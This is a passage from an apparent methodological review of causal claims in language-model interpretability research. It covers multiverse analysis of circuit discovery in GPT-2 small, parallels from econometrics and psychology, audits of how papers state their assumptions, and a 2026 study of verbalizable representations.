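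## What happens when many assumptions vary at once?

A researcher can guard against a badly chosen kind of swap by trying other kinds. Most of the studies so far changed one choice and held the rest fixed. But every published circuit depends on many choices, and two competent researchers could easily differ on all of them. These choices include the search method, the replacement activations, the prompts, the score and the number of connections to keep.

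### One at a time, to the breaking point, or all together

The cheapest approach is to start from one analysis and change a single choice at a time. This shows directly which choice moved the result, but it misses effects that need two changes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a circuit passes a faithfulness test, and the true results (invented here) are:

| Replacement activations | Ablating nodes | Ablating edges |
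|---|---|---|
| Average | passes | passes |
| Resampled | passes | fails |

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit by replacing the activations of nodes with their averages, then changes each of these two choices separately. The circuit passes every time, so she reports a robust result. But it fails when both choices are changed together, a combination she never tested.

Some assumptions come in degrees, and for these she can look for the breakdown point, which is how far the assumption can move before the conclusion changes. Take the three-digit sum again, with L carrying only x1 while the researcher believes it carries x1 + x2. She accepts a hypothesis if its IIA is at least 0.80. If a share s of her pairs have the same x2 in base and source, and she draws the rest at random, then

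IIA = s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

Her false hypothesis scores 1.00 when s = 1. The score drops below 0.80 once s is below about 0.78, so replacing less than a quarter of her pairs with random ones would overturn the conclusion. This is useful, but the method only works for assumptions that can be varied along a scale, and there is no natural scale between attention heads and SAE features.

The most thorough approach is to run every combination of choices, but the number of analyses grows quickly. For seven choices with 7, 7, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 5 options, varying one choice at a time takes 26 analyses, while running every combination takes 23,520.

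### Lessons from economics and psychology

Economists faced this problem decades earlier with regression, which estimates the effect of one variable while adjusting for others. The result often depends on which others the researcher includes. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, used murder rates in 44 American states to ask whether executions deter murder. A regression with all the available variables suggested that each execution prevented about 13 murders. He then imagined five researchers who each insisted on some variables and treated the rest as optional, and calculated the lowest and highest estimates that each could reach by dropping or combining the optional ones:

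| Imagined researcher | Change in murders per execution, lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximiser | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | −17.32 | 4.10 |

Three of the five could find that executions increase murder. Leamer decided the evidence was too fragile to support any conclusion about deterrence. He wanted researchers to report which sets of assumptions lead to which conclusions.

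His method, extreme bounds analysis, judges a result by its worst cases. McAleer and Pagan object in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* that the method is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was supposed to replace. *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (1997) looks at the whole distribution of estimates instead of its two ends. It finds that a substantial number of variables are strongly related to economic growth, which is much less pessimistic than the extreme bounds result.

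Psychologists took up the idea after a series of findings failed to replicate. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Its example was a published claim that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis gave a p-value of 0.012. Steegen and colleagues listed other ways to define high fertility, classify relationships and exclude participants, mostly taken from the original researchers' papers. Only 7 of the 120 consistent combinations gave a significant result.

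In a second study the count was 88 of 210. Under one classification of relationships, most results were not significant. Under the other two, the outcome depended on how the researcher defined fertility. This variation came partly from an ambiguous answer option on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". Steegen and colleagues recommend fixing such problems to "deflate" the multiverse, and calculate that a clearer question would have cut the 210 combinations to 70. Preregistration doesn't solve the problem, because it commits researchers to one analysis before they see the data and leaves the others unexplored.

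The specification curve (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) displays such results by sorting the estimates from smallest to largest and marking below each one the choices that produced it. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe its best-known example, an analysis of whether hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. That analysis had 1,728 specifications, too many to read from one figure, so the published plot showed 250. Simonsohn and colleagues also wanted a joint statistical test across all the specifications. Steegen and colleagues were more cautious, and said that a multiverse yields no single measure of evidence and no threshold for calling a result robust.

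In both methods, the most common result is not necessarily the most likely one, because its frequency depends on which specifications the researcher chose to include. A researcher who lists four versions of mean ablation and one of zero ablation will get mostly mean-ablation results, whichever method is right. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) avoid treating these frequencies as probabilities. They also require all the specifications to target the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, since otherwise the spread of results may reflect a change of question.

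### Why bounds on hidden confounding don't transfer

The E-value, also popular in epidemiology, measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both a treatment and an outcome to explain away the apparent effect. If people who took a drug had twice the risk of a stroke, the E-value would be 2 + √(2 × 1), or about 3.4. The hidden factor would then need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with both the drug and strokes. A similar number for patching results would be convenient.

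Leamer's algebra shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose fertiliser raises a crop's yield by β per unit and light raises it by γ per unit. If sunnier plots get more fertiliser, so that each extra unit of fertiliser comes with r more units of light, a regression of yield on fertiliser alone will estimate β + γr, where γr is the bias from leaving out light. If the farmer assigns the fertiliser at random, r is zero on average and the bias disappears.

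An interchange intervention similarly removes confounding. The researcher sets the new activation and keeps the base input the same in the rerun, so no hidden factor can have influenced both the choice of swap and the output. The bias that an E-value addresses is therefore already zero. The remaining doubts are about what the swap did, such as whether it changed anything besides the intended variable or activated a dormant pathway, and a risk ratio between a hidden cause and the treatment doesn't measure these effects.

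Leamer also warned that no experiment is entirely free of bias. In his example, a technician uses a calculator to assign fertiliser to plots at random, but the calculator overheats in the sun, so the sunny plots get none. A well-controlled patching experiment has a similar fault if the patch disturbs more than its target.

Hidden confounding matters for claims based only on observed activations. If a feature is active whenever a model refuses a request, the wording of the request may be causing both the activation and the refusal. But the researcher can usually intervene on the feature, which is better than calculating how strong the confounding would have to be to explain the correlation.

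### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale crossed the choices behind a circuit search for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. He took every option from published software, and committed publicly to the plan before the main run, with two draft abstracts ready, one for each direction the result might take. These were the choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective the search optimises | 7 |
| What replaces ablated activations | 7 |
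| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 |
| Score used to evaluate the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for how much to keep | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the replacement methods never use a corrupted prompt, which reduces the 23,520 combinations to 18,480. One search objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library that Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale left the error in place because he was testing the tool as other analysts would find it, and he ran the remaining 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the other 8,279 produced none.

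The circuits had little in common. The median pair shared 4 percent of its connections. But circuits can differ in detail and still support the same conclusion, so Mahale wrote a fixed rule that turns each circuit into a short statement. The main version records whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. He implemented the rule as ordinary code, since a language model's summaries would have added variation of their own. The specifications produced all nine possible statements:

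| Statement | Specifications | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 3,107 | 0.4109 | 0.1688 |
| Late layers, sparse | 2,153 | 0.2848 | 0.0811 |
| Late layers, moderate | 657 | 0.0869 | 0.0076 |
| Late layers, distributed | 489 | 0.0647 | 0.0042 |
| Early layers, sparse | 477 | 0.0631 | 0.0040 |
| Middle layers, moderate | 283 | 0.0374 | 0.0014 |
| Middle layers, sparse | 269 | 0.0356 | 0.0013 |
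| Middle layers, distributed | 90 | 0.0119 | 0.0001 |
| Early layers, moderate | 36 | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |

The flip rate follows from the last column. The chance that two random specifications both give the first statement is 0.4109 × 0.4109. Adding the corresponding squares for all nine statements gives the chance that the two specifications agree, about 0.2685. The flip rate is 1 minus this, or 0.7315. Mahale's figure is 0.7316 because he draws the two specifications without replacement. With nine statements, the highest possible rate is 0.889, which occurs when all nine are equally common.

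So two analysts who each chose settings at random from this grid would reach different conclusions 73.2 percent of the time. Only 41.1 percent of the specifications lead to the most common conclusion, and the second most common contradicts it about where in the network the behaviour takes place.

### How much of this is circuit size?

The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the model's 32,491. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, and the counts imply that it was "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 2,692 of that statement's 3,107 appearances. Most of the "late layers, sparse" results seem to come from circuits with ten connections. The disagreement between the two leading statements is therefore largely between circuits with ten connections and circuits with at least 15 percent of the model's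 connections, and it is not surprising that circuits so different in size are centred on different layers.

To check this, Mahale first dropped size from the statement, so that it named only the layers, and the flip rate fell to 57.3 percent. He then also compared only circuits with the same number of connections, and the rate fell to 27.1 percent, with an interval from 25.5 to 28.6. That is still above the 20 percent threshold for instability he had set in advance.

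The 27.1 percent average is lowered by circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which never disagree with others of their size and supply about 40 percent of the same-size pairs. Leaving them out of Mahale's table for the full statement raises the same-size flip rate from 27.5 percent to about 45 percent. Size explains much of the 73 percent, but not the disagreement that remains among small circuits of the same size. Researchers usually want a small circuit that a person can understand, so the 45 percent rate is probably more relevant to them.

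### Would a standard setting fix it?

If one choice caused most of the disagreement, a standards body could simply prescribe it. Mahale calculated what would remain after fixing each choice in turn:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Score | 59.4% |
| Replacement for ablated activations | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
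| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The choice of score matters most, but most of the disagreement remains even when the score is held fixed. About 77 percent of the pairs behind the 59.4 percent figure use one score, comprehensiveness, which measures how much of the behaviour is lost when the circuit is removed. A standard based on another score might therefore do better or worse.

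The structure of the circuits depends mostly on different choices than the statements do. Mahale measured structure by the logarithm of circuit size, and attributed 78.8 percent of its variation to the interaction between the replacement method and the corrupted prompt, and only 0.7 percent to the score. Structure and statements can depend on different choices because some large changes to a circuit don't affect the statement the rule produces, while some small ones do. For example, the statement stays the same if a circuit grows from 5,000 to 10,000 connections, but it may flip if a few connections in a ten-connection circuit move from late layers to early ones, even though the circuit's size doesn't change.

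Mahale concludes that a regulator who looked only at structure would standardise the replacement method and remove almost none of the instability in the claims. That follows if the regulator standardises only the replacement method. But the method's effect depends on the corrupted prompt, so a sensible standard would fix both. Each figure in the table comes from fixing a single choice, so the table can't show how much instability fixing both would remove. Summarising a full grid one choice at a time misses this interaction, just as varying one choice at a time does.

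### How far to trust the result

The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale says it is not obvious how moving to larger models would affect the results, and he has registered a smaller replication on a Pythia model but not yet run it. The narrow interval around 73.2 percent (72.5 to 73.8) describes uncertainty within his grid and doesn't extend to other models or tasks.

The discarded specifications are a more serious difficulty. No circuit met the threshold in 52.3 percent of the runs, and the rate varied enormously with the score:

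| Score | Share of runs with no circuit |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| Difference between output distributions (KL divergence) | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness makes up a quarter of the planned grid but 52 percent of the surviving specifications. Mahale disclosed this imbalance before fixing his plan, but it still affects the pooled result. Arguably, "no circuit found" should also count as a conclusion. It would then be the most common, at 52.3 percent. The statement that currently leads would fall to 19.6 percent, and the flip rate would be about 67 percent. Conclusions would still be unstable, but the typical analyst in this grid would have nothing to report.

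Mahale's size categories are less of a concern. He tried ten other definitions, one of which had no size term, and the other nine gave flip rates between 70 and 77 percent.

Discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones when Mahale pooled circuits of different sizes, but the result reversed when he held size fixed. He sees a risk of such reversals in any multiverse analysis whose specifications select objects of different sizes, and he reports the same-size figures alongside the pooled ones.

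The 73.2 percent flip rate depends on the options he listed, just as the murder estimates depended on Leamer's five lists of variables. He calls the rate a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. That doesn't follow, because adding the missing options would lower the rate if they mostly produced the leading statement.

### Could the circuits still be one mechanism?

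Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few shared connections can work equally well on each other's prompts. If that were true here, the flip rate would only measure which of many equivalent circuits a search happened to return. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues instead that a single task can have several structurally distinct mechanisms.

Mahale answers the objection by checking whether his circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of prompts. Some agreement is inevitable, because two circuits that are usually right will often be right together. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

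kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Mahale's average score was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would produce about 59.7 percent agreement, almost exactly what he observed. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This is decent evidence against treating all 7,561 circuits as equivalent, but it doesn't show that they contain different working mechanisms. The smallest circuits, which make up a third of the sample, were right on about 51 percent of prompts. If being right only means ranking the correct name above the other one, that is no better than chance, and two circuits performing at chance will disagree whatever the model does.

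The larger circuits are more informative. The most accurate reached 95 percent accuracy. If their mistakes were unrelated, two such circuits would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of prompts. Mahale found about 92 percent agreement, so the circuits rarely failed on the same prompts. But different replacement activations could cause different mistakes even in a shared mechanism. A stronger test would compare only circuits that perform well, and add the connections found by one search to another circuit to see whether they help, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

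### A rule for accepting a claim

Mahale's interest in short statements comes from European law. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the measures that help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in them. Under amendments that came into force in July 2026, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

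None of the passages that Mahale quotes mentions circuits, and a provider might satisfy them with an ordinary description of its system. His question is what would happen if a provider filed a circuit as evidence and a second analyst tried to confirm it. He proposes the following procedure:

1. List every choice and every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the rule that turns a circuit into a statement, as code that always gives the same result for the same circuit.
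3. Run the grid and find the share of specifications that give the most common statement.
4. Accept the claim only if this share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated level of disagreement.
5. Report the flip rate, the discarded runs and a breakdown of any pooled figure.

With the tolerance α set at 5, 10 or 20 percent, the leading statement needs a share of 95, 90 or 80 percent, but its share was 41.1 percent. Mahale also tried coarser and finer statements, and versions written for the people a decision affects. All six versions failed at every tolerance, including the simplest, which had only two possible values and whose leading value had a share of 72.9 percent.

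A regulator could apply the rule without deciding which ablation is correct, but the rule is better at rejecting unstable evidence than at certifying good evidence. Mahale starts from the idea that two auditors should reach the same conclusion, yet a claim with a share of exactly 80 percent would still have a flip rate between 32 and 36 percent. A provider could also pad the list with nearly identical options that support its preferred claim, or make the claim so vague that every circuit supports it, such as "The model uses its attention heads." And if all the specifications share a mistake, they can all support a false claim.

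### Should all the analyses be in one pool?

Mahale's flip rate gives every circuit equal weight, including circuits of ten connections that perform no better than guessing, which would not convince many interpretability researchers. Social scientists have been arguing about the same problem. Ganslmeier and Vlandas produced 3.6 billion estimates on four topics in political science and found widespread instability. Auspurg replied that many of the analyses were unjustified, and that only 1,152 of the 92,160 specifications in one application met her criteria. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that researchers disagree about what is justified, so a narrow list may leave out the uncertainty it is meant to measure.

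Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, thinks both sides have a point. One of his examples is the effect of union membership on wages. If people's occupations influence both whether they join a union and how much they earn, an analyst should adjust for occupation. But if joining a union changes people's occupations, adjusting for occupation removes part of the effect she wants to measure. The choice depends on a causal graph, which the wage data alone can't supply.

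His proposal is to state the rival graphs openly and group the specifications by the graphs that permit them. The researcher first fixes the effect she wants to estimate. She draws a graph for each serious position in the dispute, and software works out which specifications would validly estimate the effect if that graph were true. She then reports the results for each graph and splits the overall variance:

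total variance = average variance within graphs + variance between the graphs' averages

The first term reflects analytic choices that remain open once the causal question is settled. The second reflects the causal disagreement itself.

Pooling can make a result look too strong or too weak. In one of Okubo's simulations, where the true effect was 0.5, every pooled estimate had the same sign and 98.7 percent were significant. But the average estimates under the four candidate graphs were 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09, and the differences between them accounted for 97.5 percent of the variance. In the union data, a fifth of the pooled estimates were negative, so the wage effect looked fragile. Yet it was positive and significant under each of the six graphs that allowed an estimate.

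Okubo applied the method to regressions, but the idea also suits networks. In the earlier invented example, head A adds 3 points to the right name's score, and head B adds 2.5 when A is missing. Suppose two researchers want to know how much the information in A contributes to the answer. One thinks B reads this information from A, so B's response is part of A's effect and B should be free to change. The other thinks B is reacting to the unnatural vector that replaced A's output, and wants to hold B at its normal value.

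With B free to respond, three versions of the ablation might give effects of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With B held fixed, they might give 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The pooled average is 1.75, which neither researcher believes. The variance within each group is about 0.007 and the variance between the group averages is 1.5625, so more than 99 percent of the spread comes from the disagreement about B. Running more versions of the ablation won't resolve that disagreement, but the researchers may be able to resolve it by replacing A's output with one from another natural prompt and checking whether B still responds. Social scientists can rarely test a disputed arrow in a graph so directly.

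As Okubo notes, *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short et al., 2026), recommends a separate multiverse for each estimand, so analyses that address different questions should be kept separate. Mahale's scores include both comprehensiveness, which is close to asking whether a circuit is necessary, and sufficiency, which is close to asking whether it is enough. Some of his 73.2 percent is therefore disagreement between answers to different questions. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to learn how GPT-2 works. It has less force against his point about documentation, because if a filing doesn't specify which question its circuit is meant to answer, two honest analysts may well choose different ones.

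When estimates are grouped by graph, sampling noise alone can produce a large between-graph share. In a simulation where the disputed arrows made no difference, the share had a median of 49 percent and exceeded 90 percent in some samples. Okubo therefore recommends reading the share together with the gap between the graphs' averages and an interval for that gap. The method also can't detect an error that all the candidate graphs share. When he added a hidden confounder that none of them included, the estimates under every graph shifted by about 0.20, and the internal checks didn't reveal it.

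All the specifications in Mahale's grid share one such assumption, that GPT-2 small should be divided into attention heads and MLPs. None uses directions or SAE features, so even a flip rate of zero would not have shown that the conclusion holds for other units.

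## Do papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims?

When every specification shares an assumption, readers can judge it only if the researchers write it down. There is some evidence, of uneven quality, that researchers often don't do so.

### One patch, three explanations

Suppose a researcher claims that location L in the three-digit network sends x1 + x2 to the output through attention head H. She runs the swap from the opening example, and the output changes from 6 to 8, as she predicted. But a second head, K, also reads from L, so the change of 2 could have travelled through either head or partly through both:

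| Change carried by H | Change carried by K | Output after patching L | Output after patching L, with K held at its original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

The patch gives 8 in every case. It shows that L affects the output, but not that the effect runs through H, and repeating it on more inputs wouldn't help.

Evidence identifies a causal claim if, together with the researcher's assumptions, it rules out every alternative. If she assumes that K plays no part, the patch is enough to identify the claim. She can test that assumption by holding K at its original value, as in the last column, but she must then assume that no third path carries the change. K may be inactive in ordinary runs and respond only to the patched activation, as in the subspace illusion.

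Lin and Liu take their standard from econometrics, where researchers who make a causal claim normally say early on which assumptions it needs. For example, an economist might compare the wages of people who did and didn't take a training course. She must assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who took the course would otherwise have earned as much as those who didn't. An interpretability researcher who chooses her own swaps needs other assumptions instead.

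### What each method takes for granted

Lin and Liu list common assumptions for four methods, as examples and not as a fixed set of requirements:

| Method | What a causal reading assumes | Usual score | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal path, the patch activates no dormant path, and the output measure reflects the behaviour in question | Change in logit difference | The effect may have travelled along a dormant or parallel path |
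| SAEs | The features are the model's own, don't split into simpler ones, stand for one concept each, and include everything that matters causally | Change in behaviour when researchers activate a feature | The feature has an effect, but other ways of dividing up the activations may be just as good |
| Causal abstraction | The match between activations and variables survives intervention, and the search has found a real alignment | IIA | The map may have learned a spurious alignment |
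| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace, ablation removes all of it, and any change in behaviour is due to losing that concept | Effect of the ablation | No effect may mean that the concept is spread out, not that it is absent |

Probing with ablation can mislead. Suppose a probe finds five neurons that predict whether a sentence is in the past tense. A researcher ablates them, and the model still uses tenses correctly. She might conclude that the model doesn't use this information, but fifty other neurons could carry it too. If the model does get worse, the cause may be the loss of something else the five neurons carried, such as whether the subject is plural. She therefore wants to remove all of the concept and nothing else. Canby and colleagues call these goals completeness and selectivity, and treat them as competing, since a broader ablation is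 more likely to remove other information.

Stronger claims require more of these assumptions. "Patching L changed the output by 2" requires hardly any, while "This circuit is how the model does the task" requires assuming that the circuit includes every path that matters. The table doesn't make this distinction, so it may suggest that even a modest patching result is doubtful. The usual scores also test more than the table implies. A high IIA is direct evidence that an alignment holds under the swaps the researcher ran. It doesn't show whether the alignment would hold under other swaps, or whether the score comes from the map rather than the network, though she can check the latter by repeating the test on an untrained network.

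### An audit of ten papers, then thirty

Lin and Liu wanted to know whether researchers disclose such assumptions. They chose ten well-known papers from 2023 and 2024, on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing, and one coder answered four questions about each. They then gave two coders a set of 30 papers:

| Question | Result for the 10 papers | Agreement between coders on the 30 papers | Kappa |
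|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit, 8 implicit | 80% | 0.56 |
| Identification assumptions | 0 in a section of their own, 6 discussed in part, 4 not stated | 57% | 0.26 |
| Attempt to falsify the claim | 0 full tests, 3 partial, 7 none | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation score used in place of identification | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

Eight of the ten papers, at least in part, offer a score such as faithfulness or IIA as support for a causal claim without saying what else must be true for the claim to follow. The two exceptions, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, are both critiques of interpretability methods, so they are about the difference between a good score and a correct explanation.

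The coders again recorded no section on identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers. They counted 19 papers that used a score in place of identification under Lin and Liu's stricter rule for resolving disagreements, and 26 under the looser one. The difference is the seven papers on which the coders disagreed (77 percent agreement), which only the looser rule includes.

The result for the 30 papers is much weaker than it sounds, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. A section on assumptions would be in the main text, so the coders were almost certain to find none. They also couldn't know whether a paper that cited a score in its abstract discussed the score's limits later. Activation patching had the lowest rate under the stricter rule, at two of seven papers, compared with all six SAE papers and all three on causal abstraction. Lin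 and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made its users more careful. But the samples are very small, and the difference may only reflect what people put in abstracts.

The coders agreed on assumptions for 57 percent of papers, and the kappa of 0.26 implies that they would have agreed on about 42 percent by chance. They couldn't settle whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure. When another coder went through the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier, stricter codes was lower still, with a kappa of 0.08 for assumptions and 0.25 for the use of scores. Lin and Liu argue that this ambiguity strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. That may be partly right, but unclear coding rules or abstracts too short to settle the question would produce the same disagreement.

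The ten-paper audit is better evidence because its coder searched the main texts, but the sample is small and the authors chose it by hand. Even in a random sample of ten papers, finding no such section would be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with up to 26 percent of the literature having one.

Some of the codes are also debatable. The audit records no attempt at falsification in the IOI study, and Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues reported both the backup heads and the failures of their completeness tests, though they didn't list completeness as a numbered assumption. A second coder who had read the full paper might well have coded the study differently.

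The audit found that ten prominent papers had no section on identification assumptions, but it gives little evidence of how common this is. Lin and Liu say their position doesn't depend on how common it is. They mainly argue that nobody can evaluate a causal claim without knowing the conditions under which it follows from the data, and that argument would hold even if most papers already met the standard.

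### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A paper may have no such section and still describe its results accurately. Joshi and colleagues therefore compare the wording of claims with the evidence for them. They use the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
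|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
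| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Invented numbers show why the first two levels can come apart. Suppose half of all prompts mention weapons. On those prompts a certain feature is active and the model refuses 60 percent of the time. On the rest, the feature is inactive and the model refuses 10 percent of the time. The overall refusal rate is 35 percent. If the wording of the prompt causes both the activation and the refusals, and the feature itself does nothing, then

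p(refusal | feature active) = 0.60

p(refusal | do(feature active)) = 0.35

The second line gives the refusal rate when a researcher switches the feature on for every prompt. The feature predicts refusal well but has no effect on it.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in current interpretability research. This seems too pessimistic for claims about particular activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether the model refuses. A doctor has no equivalent way to find out what would have happened to the same patient without the drug.

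They also raise the harder problem of specifying what else is allowed to change in the rerun. In the earlier example of heads A and B, A's contribution on a given prompt depends on whether B's output can change in response. Joshi and colleagues leave open, as one of their research questions, when a patch amounts to a true counterfactual.

### From a patch to "the mechanism"

One of their case studies is a common step in circuit research. A researcher patches a set of components S, the behaviour changes, and she writes that S is the mechanism. Her evidence is that, averaged over prompts x,

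p(output | do(S := new value), x) differs from p(output | x)

This is a result about an intervention. "The mechanism" adds that the model needs S, and that no other set of components would do.

Suppose she has 100 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and restoring S brings back the right answer on 90 of them. She then runs two more tests:

1. She corrupts S in the clean runs. The answer changes on only 30 prompts, so on the other 70 the model can do without S.
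2. She restores a different set, T, while holding S at its corrupted values. The right answer returns on 85 prompts, so T can usually produce it without help from S.

The second test holds S fixed because T might otherwise succeed just by coming earlier on the same path and passing its information through S. After both tests, it is still true that restoring S recovers the right answer on 90 percent of these prompts, but S is not unique, and on most prompts it is not necessary.

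Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, which helps show whether a mechanism is necessary. To claim that the mechanism is unique, the researcher must also say what would count as a rival, because she can rule out a defined group of alternatives, such as every set of three attention heads, but not every possible one.

### Does the wording go further than the evidence?

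To see how often this happens, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. They assigned a level to each claim's method and a level to its wording. For example, they classed patching as an intervention and put the terms "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" at the highest level. They counted a gap when a claim's wording was at a higher level than its method.

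They excluded one claim that had no experimental method. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5 percent, with an interval of about 44 to 63 percent) had a gap. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. In a typical two-level gap, researchers described a probing result by saying that a model "encodes" something. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the gaps, since the rate was about 53 percent both in abstracts and elsewhere.

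Language models did most of the classification. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of labels with human oversight, and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims independently. People defined the levels and organised a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84 percent needed no correction. Nobody outside this process independently classified the full set.

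Agreement between the seven models was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, which the second score did not meet. All seven models assigned the same level to the wording of only 34.4 percent of claims. The models may also share biases, because their training data probably included much of the same interpretability research.

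The rate of gaps also depends on the coding rules. "The circuit" may mean only "the circuit we found", and many researchers use "encodes" to mean that a probe can read the information. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 gaps that rested only on such conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0 percent. They conclude that 47 to 54 percent is the robust range. But when Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9 percent of claims, below that range.

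Their coding rules put "encodes" at the highest level, but the checklist they offer to other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Under the checklist, a probing result with that wording would have no gap.

About half of these claims could therefore be read as stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking this figure to mean that half the findings are wrong. One paper in their sample claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was stronger than its evidence supported, but several groups had replicated its findings. In their abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Joshi and colleagues name sensitivity to assumptions as one requirement for findings that generalise. This requirement is separate from how claims are worded.

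### Alternatives tested in a large 2026 study

Some researchers test their assumptions thoroughly without calling them identification assumptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude models reason with a small set of representations that the models can also put into words. To find these representations, the researchers calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, now or later in the text. Averaging the results over 1,000 prompts gives one direction per token. They call the set of combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

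They tried several other ways to calculate the directions. They measured effects at the last layer or the one before it, held attention patterns fixed, counted only present or only future effects, and replaced the mean with the median. They also varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000. They scored each version on how well it recovered words that a model must work out on the way to an answer, such as "Mars" on the way to "red", and on how much ablating a word's direction changed the output.

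The results were fairly consistent across these tests. With as few as ten prompts, the tool beat two older techniques that also translate activations into words, the logit lens and the tuned lens. Restricting the average to certain kinds of text or positions did not meaningfully improve the tool. The tests cover how the tool was built more than the broader claim about reasoning.

Another experiment addresses the same problem as heads H and K. Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept, such as a sport, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of something and name it, then swapped one concept for another. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's top five answers on 59 percent of trials, although this part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. Swapping the outside part at the same strength did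 so on 5 percent of trials.

That 5 percent could have come through a separate route to the output, or the part outside the J-space could have worked by changing the J-space in later layers. A follow-up test repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels in every layer and position. The effect fell to zero, which supports the second explanation.

The J-space paper concludes that the J-space part "is responsible for" a concept's availability for verbal report. That phrase belongs to the highest level under the coding rules of Joshi and colleagues, so the claim would probably count as having a gap, even though this experiment supplies some of the extra evidence that the stronger wording needs. Anthropic writes in its public summary that J-space patterns "causally mediate" performance in certain tasks. "Mediates" belongs to the level of interventions, which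 matches the experiments.

Gurnee and colleagues also disclose choices they couldn't fully justify. They call the number of directions allowed in a J-space combination "somewhat arbitrary", and say that their judgement of where the J-space stops serving reasoning and starts preparing the next word was somewhat post hoc. The basic method finds only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. They developed an extension for longer phrases but suspect it can be improved.

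It is also unclear why the method mostly returns noise in the first third of the model's layers. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain something it could put into words but in a form the method can't read. The noise would be the same in both cases, so applying the method to more prompts would not show which explanation is right.

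## What should a sensitivity report contain?

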